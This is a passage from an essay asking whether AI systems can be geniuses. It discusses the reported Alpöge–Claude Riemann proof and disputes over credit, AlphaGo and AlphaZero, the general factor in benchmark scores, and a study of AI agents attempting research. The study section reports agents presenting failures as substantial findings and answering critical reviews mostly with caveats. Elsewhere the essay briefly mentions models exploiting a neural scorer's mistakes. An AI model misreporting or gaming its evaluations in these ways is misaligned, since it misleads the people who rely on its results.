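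The Riemann hypothesis may become another case for Merton's list. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that on the day Alpöge announced his proof, another mathematician announced a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had not used AI. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, calls the draft credible and its approach completely different. Masullo says the draft is not fit for submission.

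If Masullo's proof holds, people did not need AI to settle the question, though they might still have needed it to find Claude's argument. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, says in Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* that he doubts any human was about to find that argument. By Merton's standard, we should compare the roughly twelve years Masullo spent on the problem with the few weeks Alpöge and Claude spent on it. One such comparison is not enough, since Merton's argument about Kelvin rested on 32.

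### Fields that prize brilliance

Gatekeepers' stereotypes would make no difference if recognition depended only on merit. Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues studied a related question in *Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines* (2015). They asked 1,820 academics in 30 disciplines at American universities how strongly they agreed with statements such as the claim that a top scholar needs a special aptitude that can't be taught. They compared each discipline's average answer with the share of its American doctorates that women earned in 2011.

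Disciplines that prized brilliance more had fewer women (a correlation of −0.60), and the pattern was about as strong within the sciences as within the humanities and social sciences. This helps explain why women earned more than 70 percent of doctorates in psychology but less than 35 percent in philosophy, which has no laboratories and little mathematics. Differences in working hours and in how selective the disciplines were did not explain the pattern. Disciplines that prized brilliance also had fewer Black Americans, but not fewer Asian Americans, which fits the stereotypes Americans hold about these groups.

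Donna Ginther and Shulamit Kahn objected that the disciplines also differ in how much mathematics they require. When they added the test scores of each discipline's graduate applicants, beliefs about brilliance no longer predicted the share of women. Cimpian and Leslie replied that the measures in that analysis overlapped too much to separate their effects, and that beliefs still mattered in analyses that avoided this overlap. An analysis of only 30 disciplines can't easily settle the question.

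Daniel Storage and colleagues (2016) searched about 14 million student reviews of university teachers and found fewer women and Black Americans in disciplines whose students more often wrote "brilliant" or "genius". Lin Bian and colleagues (2017) told children about a "really, really smart" person, without mentioning the person's sex, and asked them to pick that person from pictures of men and women. At five, girls chose their own sex as often as boys did, but from six they did so less often.

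The studies make it likely that people apply words like "genius" partly according to who they expect a genius to be, though they don't show that the stereotypes cause women to leave. This is a problem for anyone who treats eminence as a measure of ability, as Galton did. It is also awkward for the social view, because if a person becomes a genius only when gatekeepers say so, the gatekeepers cannot have overlooked any women who were geniuses.

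### Whether Mendel was a genius before 1900

Gregor Mendel, a friar in what is now Brno, spent eight years breeding peas. When hybrids of round-seeded and wrinkled-seeded plants fertilized themselves, he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones in the next generation, a ratio close to three to one. He explained the ratio by supposing that each plant has two hereditary factors for a trait and passes on one of them at random. He published this in 1866, but few biologists noticed, and he died in 1884. In 1900 three botanists reported similar results, and biologists discovered that Mendel had found them first.

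If recognition makes someone a genius, Mendel became one in 1900, sixteen years after his death, although neither he nor his paper had changed. A defender of the social view can accept this, since people do acquire some properties after death, as Vincent van Gogh did when he became a bestselling painter. But the biologists of 1900 thought their predecessors had missed something, and their predecessors could only have missed something that was already there.

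The history supports the social view a little more than this suggests. The historian Robert Olby argued in 1979 that Mendel was mainly trying to find out how hybrids behave and whether they could become new species, and did not see himself as founding a science of heredity. Carl Correns, one of the three botanists, had an obvious motive for giving the credit to Mendel, who was dead, because another of the three, Hugo de Vries, had beaten him to publication. So the gatekeepers of 1900 did help decide what Mendel's paper was about, but they could do this only because it contained the ratios and the explanation.

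Recognition is better understood as evidence of genius than as what makes someone a genius. The Catholic Church sees sainthood this way. When a pope canonizes someone, he declares that the person is in heaven but does not put them there. Recognition can mislead, since people can overlook a genius or acclaim someone who isn't one. It is stronger evidence when the judges know the subject and have reached their opinions separately, because critics who repeat a famous critic add little evidence beyond his opinion.

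Some criteria for genius depend on an audience, however. Kant required works that others can use as models, and Simonton requires a lasting contribution. Mendel's paper was hardly a model for anyone before 1900, and the botanists who rediscovered his ratios did so largely without his help. He is therefore a less certain case on the achievement reading than his fame suggests, though a stronger one if genius is a quality of mind.

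### The Riemann prize and who deserves the title

The conferred-title standard is the easiest for an AI system to meet, because the system only has to persuade people to call it a genius. It is also the standard under which people can most easily withhold the title. In a 2023 study, Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-generated pictures but told them that humans had made some of them. People gave higher ratings to the pictures they thought humans had made. If the audience's verdict makes a work great, then its greatness can depend on who the audience is told made it.

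Mathematics has a more careful procedure for assigning credit. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The prize does not confer the title of genius, but the institute has to decide who deserves the credit. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) normally require publication in a refereed journal, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no journal had published a full written account by December 2026, so an award before December 2028 is very unlikely.

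The Clay Mathematics Institute has not said who, if anyone, will get the money. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and, The Week reports, said "We haven't decided." In its latest statement, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the institute credits Alpöge with announcing that a proof "had been found" and avoids saying who found it. It maintains that the principles behind the rules are still valid, including "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

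That condition separates accepting a proof from understanding it, which Csikszentmihalyi's third step treats as one. Gatekeepers used to accept a proof because they had followed it. Here, two groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library accepted the proof as correct within a day because of computer checks, while the mathematicians who would have to explain it were only starting to read it. *The New Indian Express* quotes Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, as saying that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from it. If he is right, the proof has added a true statement to mathematics but has barely changed how mathematicians think, and a strict follower of Csikszentmihalyi would have to wait before calling it creative.

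The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. In mathematics, as in racing, money and fame can go to different parties. The owner of a winning horse in America usually gets about 80 percent of the prize money and the jockey about 10 percent, but far more people remember Secretariat, who won the Triple Crown in 1973, than his jockey, Ron Turcotte.

Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller* concludes from the rules that only persons can receive the prize money, which excludes Claude. Observers disagree about who should get the fame. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that the groups that checked the proof congratulated only Alpöge, whereas the title of Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, names Claude first. The case for Alpöge is that he chose the approach,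 and that Galileo, not his telescope, gets the credit for finding Jupiter's moons. But the comparison is imperfect, because Alpöge admits that Claude supplied steps in an argument he has yet to master.

The comparison with owners in racing overstates the developer's claim to credit. Leopold Mozart deserves credit for teaching his son, but not for writing *Don Giovanni*. OpenAI seems to want fame more than money for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Port reports in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that the company will not seek the Clay prize and wants only recognition of its models' success.

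People whose earlier work made a solution possible can also have a claim to the prize. The Clay rules require special attention to whether a solution "depends crucially" on earlier published insights, and allow the institute to include their authors in the award. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who works on the same equations, insists that the key ideas behind the Navier–Stokes result belong to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) imagined those two receiving the whole prize, on the assumption that an AI could not. Grigori Perelman, the only person to have won a Clay prize, turned it down partly because the institute had not also honoured Richard Hamilton, whose work he had built on.

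This rule helps only people whose contribution someone can identify. A language model learns from millions of authors, and usually nobody can trace which of them made a particular step possible. Conrad says Masullo avoided AI partly because he feared a model would use his ideas without credit.

If the institute cannot settle who deserves the credit, it can withhold the prize. Deliberating would be strange if the institute's decision created the achievement. Bridson and his colleagues are trying to find out who did what, and they could get it wrong.

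### Whether a genius can have a million copies

People expect geniuses to be rare, and praise means little if it applies to nearly everyone. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents running on one model found the Navier–Stokes result. An ability that any customer could rent by the hour seems too common to count as genius.

Counting each copy of a model separately gives silly answers. With about 8.2 billion people in the world, a million copies would make up about one in 8,200 of people and copies together, which is rarer than Galton's eminent men at one in 4,000. Three million copies would make up about one in 2,700, and the model would no longer qualify. A company could then disqualify its model by running more copies, without changing anything the model can do.

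It makes more sense to count achievements. *King Lear* is still a work of genius after millions of copies have been printed, because only one person had to write it. A proof of a theorem can be historically creative in Boden's sense only if it is the first or contains new ideas. A million copies of an AI system that can all prove the Riemann hypothesis add nothing to the first proof. But copies can also work on different problems, and *Hindustan Times* reports that people using AI have solved hundreds of long-standing problems since September. If that continues, mathematicians will probably raise the standard for great work, as they did for calculation once everyone had a calculator.

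A higher standard for genius need not demote anyone from the past. People judge Zerah Colburn's arithmetic against what other children could do in their heads, although a calculator would beat him. Any phone can now beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but people still call him a genius and not the phone. This suggests that when people call someone a genius, they are comparing that person with other humans. They also make some allowance for circumstances, as they do for the self-taught Ramanujan.

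If AI systems are compared only with people, every phone is a chess genius, which almost nobody believes. Comparing AI systems with one another would give the title to the best of a poor group, and a system could lose it within months when a better one came out. An absolute standard of originality and worth avoids both problems. A machine could meet that standard however many copies of it exist. The standard also leaves open how many of today's machines, or of the people we now call geniuses, deserve the name.

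## Whether great achievement and general ability come apart in AI systems

Human savants have remarkable skills without high general ability, but none is known to have changed a science or founded a school of art. By contrast, the program AlphaGo could only play Go, but it changed the way professionals play the game.

### AlphaGo's move 37

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. The most famous move of the match was the 37th of the second game, a stone AlphaGo placed on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Professionals had learned to avoid such moves because they let the opponent build territory along the edge. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of the move at 1 in 10,000, and Gigaom's *AI Minute* explains that this was the chance of a human playing it. The estimate came from the network trained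 on expert games. AlphaGo also uses this network to suggest which moves to explore, so it played move 37 despite a strong bias against it.

AlphaGo could do so because its search gives a bonus to rarely tried moves. At each step, it adds the bonus to each move's average result so far and follows the move with the highest total. The bonus is proportional to *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*), where *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of continuations the program has tried from that position, and *n* is the number that began with this move.

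Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.3 and another 0.0001. At first the likelier move's bonus is 3,000 times as large. After 10,000 continuations, 5,000 of which began with that move, its bonus falls to 0.3 × 100 / 5,001, or 0.006. The other move, still untried, now has a bonus of 0.0001 × 100 / 1, or 0.01. AlphaGo can therefore eventually try an unlikely move, and it keeps returning to that move if the results are good. As *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out, the estimated value of move 37 must have been very high to make up for its low probability.

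The odds of 1 in 10,000 are for a human player choosing move 37. Given the same position again, AlphaGo itself might choose it almost every time, because only its search has a random element. Simonton's *p* would then be close to 1, and his formula would give the move a low score for creativity even though it astonished professionals. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move convinced him that AlphaGo was creative. His own best move of the match, the 78th of the fourth game, was just as improbable, and he won that game.

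### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. The learning method was general, but each trained network could play only one game. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that strong players could learn. Finding them would suggest that the program does more than calculate further than people can.

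1. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected.
2. They kept the patterns that carried information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games.
3. They checked that another AI system could learn each pattern from examples and use it to choose moves.
4. They found chess positions that illustrated the remaining patterns and used them as puzzles.

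Four grandmasters tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Their percentage scores work out to 13 correct answers out of 52 before studying the solutions and 24 after. Individual gains ranged from 6 to 42 percentage points, though the smallest gain was a single extra puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so practice or easier puzzles could explain some of the improvement. Answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's choice.

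The grandmasters' comments are better evidence that they had met new ideas. In one position, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to that square. Advancing the pawn weakens the defence of Black's king, though it seems to gain Black a free move, and White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still come out ahead. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever. Schut and colleagues suggest that players are biased by principles such as getting the king to safety early, which nobody taught AlphaZero.

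If Go and chess count as demanding and valued fields, these programs show that original and influential work does not require general ability. But games suit narrow systems unusually well, because the rules never change, everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and a program can play millions of practice games. Such work might still require general ability in fields that lack all three features.

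### The general factor in benchmark scores

Language models that are better in one subject seem to be better in others as well. A model that beats another at chemistry questions usually beats it at programming too. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation is nearly as high between benchmarks in different subjects as between those in the same subject.

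Researchers can summarize this pattern with a general factor, much as psychologists do with human test scores. The simplest method is principal component analysis.

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that 12 benchmarks have a total variance of 12.
3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1.
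4. Divide the variance of that sum by the total.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, combined the July 2026 scores of 96 versions of leading models on 12 benchmarks into a weighted sum. This sum accounted for 79.4 percent of the total variance (9.53 of 12). The figure is typically 40 to 60 percent for batteries of tests given to humans (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

The share depends a good deal on which models and benchmarks researchers choose. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* put it at about half. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 percent, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Researchers also disagree about how many smaller factors exist. *ADELE technical blog*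 contrasts an analysis that found three factors with another that found one.

Krakauer thinks the general factor has begun to break up. In his data from four benchmarks, the share of variance explained by this factor, the first component, fell from 92 percent among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent among those released since September 2024, when developers began to specialize models in reasoning. But the 64 percent figure comes from only four models, and with so few, the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even in random scores. Zhu's much larger sample shows no such drop, although the benchmarks differ.

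### How training scale alone can produce a general factor

A strong general factor doesn't show that models have a general ability. Suppose a company builds four models, each with ten times the computing power of the one before, and separate teams train them in three unrelated skills. More computing power improves every skill, so scores on all three would rise together and produce a strong general factor even though the skills are unrelated.

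| Model | Computing power | Chemistry | Translation | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 55 | 40 |
| C | 100 | 50 | 45 | 60 |
| D | 1,000 | 90 | 85 | 80 |

I made up scores for four models in chemistry, translation and programming. In each subject, the models got 20, 40, 60 and 80 points for their scale. I then adjusted their chemistry scores by +10, −10, −10 and +10 and their translation scores by −5, +15, −15 and +5, and left programming unchanged. Chemistry correlates with translation at 0.82 and with programming at 0.91, and translation correlates with programming at 0.89. The first component accounts for 92 percent of the variance, more than in Zhu's data. But if you subtract the points for scale, the correlation between chemistry and translation is exactly zero.

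The numbers of dentists, bakeries and cinemas also rise together from town to town, because larger towns have more of everything, not because any town has a general power that produces all three. A factor describes differences between models, so it cannot show how any one model works inside. Factor analysis would also miss a general ability that every model in the sample had to the same degree, because that ability would explain none of the differences between them.

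Real models also differ in age, and newer ones tend to be larger and better trained. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in models' scores on the general factor. In a related analysis that counts only the variance benchmarks have in common, removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no drop. Removing the effect of date also removes genuine progress, so even a large drop would not have shown that the factor was an illusion.

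Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for the factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, and they work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

A weaker second factor slightly favours the contingent world. The models that scored highest on it were versions of Claude, which were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and some mathematics. This fits Anthropic's emphasis on programming. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that Claude was still stronger at software engineering than its overall score would suggest, but that its gap in mathematics might be closing. Six months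 later, Alpöge announced the Riemann proof he had worked out with Claude. Anthropic may have trained Claude harder on mathematics, or Claude may have improved generally, so its progress in mathematics doesn't settle which explanation is right.

### Uneven results in 2026

OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, are less uniform than the correlations suggest. Business Today's *OpenAI has announced GPT 6 Astra, says the “AGI era” has arrived* reports scores of 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports a score of 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, which tests multi-step professional tasks.

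Percentages on different tests are not directly comparable, because 60 percent on a very hard test can be more impressive than 98 percent on an easy one. But few mathematicians could solve many FrontierMath problems outside their own specialities, while many office workers can use a computer competently. A person with this profile would be very unusual.

The weaker scores are rising. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the successor it released that November scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam. Reliability is still a problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the new model answered 62.5 percent of the questions on a financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts. If errors were independent and equally likely on every question, the model would be right about 91 percent of the time on a single attempt,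 since 0.91^5 is roughly 0.625. That rate is good enough for a mathematician looking for a proof, who needs only one success, but not for an accountant, who needs to be right consistently.

Models may also lack some abilities that most benchmarks don't test. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an experiment in which models repeatedly played a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, to see whether they would learn from their mistakes. As of July, Epoch saw little evidence that they did. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. A model could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

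### AI agents as researchers

Research is a better test than wedding planning of whether great achievement needs broader abilities. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model access, further computing power for experiments, and access to the open web. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

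The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to those of the original researchers, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the failures as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They spent less than half of their model budget. They received warnings in dozens of rounds of automated review that the papers were not good enough, and mostly responded by adding caveats.

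These are failures at some of the hurdles in Shockley's model of scientific output, including recognizing a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and profiting from criticism. If abilities at the hurdles multiply together, excellent engineering cannot make up for these failures. The results give less support to Wolf's view that models lack originality, since one paper received 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest mark for any aspect of quality.

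Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model was probably not the main cause. But both companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

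### Training on answers that a program can check

The most likely cause of this unevenness is that training works best where a program can check the answers. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a mathematics problem and gets the right answer four times. The training software makes the steps in those four attempts more likely and the steps in the others less likely, then moves on to another problem. It can do this millions of times without a person marking the answers.

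In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training a model with rewards had raised its score on a mathematics competition for American school students from 15.6 to 71 percent. The rewards depended mainly on whether the final answer was right or whether a program passed its tests. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to score the answers, because a model can learn to exploit that network's mistakes instead of improving its work.

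Nobody has an equally good automatic test of whether a research question is worth asking. Experts can judge the results, but they are slow and expensive, and the importance of a finding may not be clear for years. The lack of such a test would explain why the agents in the study could write working code but not a good paper. AlphaZero also fits this explanation, because it could learn from the result of every game.

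Checkable answers cannot be the whole explanation, because a program can also check whether a model has filled in a form correctly. Computer use has other difficulties, such as reading a cluttered screen and completing many steps without a mistake. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 50-step task without an error only about 60 percent of the time. Checking an answer also helps only if the model can learn from the result. The board game has clear outcomes, but the models play it after their training has ended.

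The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar conclusion about people in 2009. Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Klein admired the intuition of firefighters and nurses. They agreed that people should trust an expert's intuition only if two conditions hold. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with good feedback. Chess meets both conditions, but picking individual shares does not, even when the stockbroker feels confident.

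Kahneman and Klein also observed that professionals can have sound intuition in one part of their job but not in another. An auditor may be good at judging ordinary accounts but poor at noticing signs of fraud. Human ability can therefore be uneven too, though few people are as uneven as a model that solves research-level mathematics but makes mistakes in a spreadsheet.

By this standard, we also should not put too much trust in human researchers' judgement of new work, since the feedback they get is slow and ambiguous. Kirgis and colleagues report that when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions. This matters most for borderline papers, and the agents' papers were far from borderline. But it suggests that a model trained to agree with human reviewers would learn some of their errors along with their judgement.

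### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that we should expect AI systems to have uneven abilities. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. Human intelligence seems familiar to people because they share its strengths and blind spots. AI systems have a different structure and history, so their intelligence is likely to be "strange", with superhuman insight in some areas and surprising errors in others.

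Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that no single scale can rank all minds without arbitrary choices. Suppose an AI system scores 98 for mathematics and 60 for office work, and a person scores 40 and 90. Which of them ranks higher depends on how the two scores are weighted, and nothing about intelligence itself determines the right weights. If the scores count equally, the system averages 79 and the person 65. If office work counts four times as much as mathematics, the person averages 80 and the system about 68.

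This argument is weaker when one system is better than another at everything, because then the weights make no difference. It is also weaker for comparisons between language models, whose scores mostly rise together. Zhu found that a simple average of models' scores on the other benchmarks accounted for 77 percent of the variation in their scores on tests of professional work. A single scale is therefore reasonable for comparing language models with one another, but not with people.

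Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply their view to images that fool AI systems. Engineers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program labels it completely differently. Experiments in 2019 showed that such programs can be responding consistently to real features of the image that people cannot see, which challenges critics' claim that these errors prove the program never understood the image. Humans also fall for optical illusions, but we don't conclude from this that they lack general intelligence.

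They therefore reject two common arguments: that a bizarre failure on one task shows that a system lacks general intelligence, and that a brilliant success, such as a high score on an IQ test, shows that the system has it. A high IQ score is evidence of other abilities in people, but it may not be in a machine.

LeCun's point that AI cannot drive a car unaided and Musk's claim that the Riemann proof marks the arrival of superintelligence each rest on one kind of task. Both are some evidence, since driving and long proofs involve many abilities. But critics and companies can always find another odd failure or success to publicize. It would be more informative to choose a wide range of unrelated tasks in advance, including some that developers have not trained their models to do, and report all the results.

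## What AI systems have discovered, and what their human partners contributed

People chose the question in nearly all the best-known AI discoveries of 2026. The AI systems' share of the remaining work, which included finding an approach, working it out and checking the result, is often disputed.

### Discoveries before the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI describes this as the first time a large language model had settled a fairly famous problem. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with unit spacing, each point has four nearest neighbours, which makes about 2*n* pairs. But each point also has eight neighbours a knight's move away, so shrinking the grid until a knight's move is one unit long gives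 about 4*n* pairs. Larger grids allow even better choices of distance, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than these. He supplied the question, the grid construction and the conjecture that the model disproved.

In July, Levent Alpöge used the model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns maps made of polynomials in several complex variables. The conjecture is that if such a map has an inverse in a small region around every point, it has a polynomial inverse everywhere. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, suggested the problem and that several independent mathematicians verified the disproof.

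It is much harder to divide the credit for OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations. In them, *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity and *f* an outside force:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*

The question is whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents worked on a version in which the mathematician may choose the force, *f*. This is difficult because the force has to stay smooth even at the moment when the flow does not. Without that requirement, you could write down any flow that breaks down and solve the equation for *f*.

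Outside OpenAI, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to the programmer Simon Willison, they had a breakthrough on 15 August and then learned that an OpenAI team was taking a similar approach. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that Buckmaster described their progress hours before OpenAI's announcement. He credited the basic idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had been developing it for several years.

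During the dispute, Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* puts the cost of OpenAI's run at $15 million, or about $1,500 for each of its 10,000 agents. OpenAI wrote its result in Lean, but that doesn't show where the approach came from. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result.

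OpenAI released hundreds more results on 6 October. Understanding AI counted 706 significant results, The Next Web counted 722 papers, and a third press report gave a figure of more than 300 findings. These counts can all be correct, because one paper can prove several theorems and another only a minor variation. People had posed many of the problems long before. Many of the papers came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

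Biology has no proof checker like Lean. In September, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, Claude deserves credit only for what it added to those findings. The best way to identify what it added would be to compare the material the researchers gave Claude with its responses.

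### Claude's summer attempt at the Riemann hypothesis

In late July, Anthropic employee Jarred Sumner asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried more than 600 approaches and failed. At the next session, in August, Sumner encouraged it to have faith in its abilities, and Claude replied that this was not a confidence problem it could fix by believing harder.

Sumner and Claude then turned to an easier question. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line, and they asked what share could be proved to lie there. Mathematicians had known since 1989 that the share was at least 40 percent. Claude raised that minimum to 67.25 percent, but Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* explains that even a figure close to 100 percent would leave room for exceptions. Scientific American's *No,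 Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* concluded that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined the work, while another employee formalized it in Lean with Claude. Youness Lamzouri, a specialist at the University of Lorraine, gave up on Claude's paper after a couple of hours because it was too complicated. He instead read the articles it drew on and noticed that an extra constraint on the equations made much of the complicated mathematics unnecessary. His simpler proof gave the same 67.25 percent and some new facts. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard thought that Claude's proof contained new ideas and that Lamzouri's made them clearer.

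In the same month, Anthropic reports, a team of Claude agents wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had first proved in the 1990s. The agents ran largely on their own for eleven days. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only part they wrote in Lean, the language of the proof, was the one-line statement of the theorem. This was impressive, but mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true and had a proof to follow. A system's ability to work independently can therefore differ greatly from its ability to have original ideas.

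### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Alpöge was unusually well prepared to work on the Riemann hypothesis. He graduated first in his class at Harvard and took a doctorate at Princeton. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he told a Turkish television channel after college that he dreamed of solving it. He worked on it with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks.

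Alpöge describes the collaboration in the four-page note he published with the proof on 20 November. He writes that he set the direction by combining two quite different ideas from a simplified problem, one of which was itself new. He then guided Claude to the right setting for using them on the real problem. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him. Much of the argument uses automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, a branch of mathematics in which he says he has little mastery.

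A third contributor was a rival company's AI system. On 6 October OpenAI had announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, under which the zeros stay some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he never expected to see even that proved in his lifetime, and calls the full result "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Alpöge praises another argument in OpenAI's release, one he recognized as a weak form of a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. The timeline in Alpöge's note also begins on 6 October.

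Alpöge's account is the best evidence of who did what, but Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge warns that he is partly paraphrasing a machine-written summary that "might make zero sense". He also works for Anthropic, whose shares had started trading the day before, so he had a reason to praise Claude. He says the cynical explanation of the timing is false. But he had dreamed of solving this problem for years, so he had an equally good reason to emphasize his own part.

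Alpöge's guidance seems to have mattered, since Claude failed in the summer with Sumner's encouragement and later succeeded with Alpöge's ideas. But OpenAI published its results between the two attempts, and Alpöge may have used a stronger version of Claude, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of his guidance. Anthropic could test this by giving the November model everything that was public on 6 October, without Alpöge's suggestions, and running it many times.

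### One of Claude's steps

Alpöge says one of Claude's suggestions is enough to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Restating the hypothesis in terms of prime numbers helps explain why.

If we go through the whole numbers up to *X* and add the natural logarithm of *p* each time we reach a prime *p* or one of its powers, such as *p*² or *p*³, the total is close to *X* when *X* is large. Up to 10, the numbers that count are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the total is about 7.8. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the total never differs from *X* by much more than √*X*, which is a million when *X* is a trillion. A single zero off the line, at 0.75 instead of 0.5, would allow errors of roughly *X*<sup>0.75</sup>, which is a billion for the same *X*.

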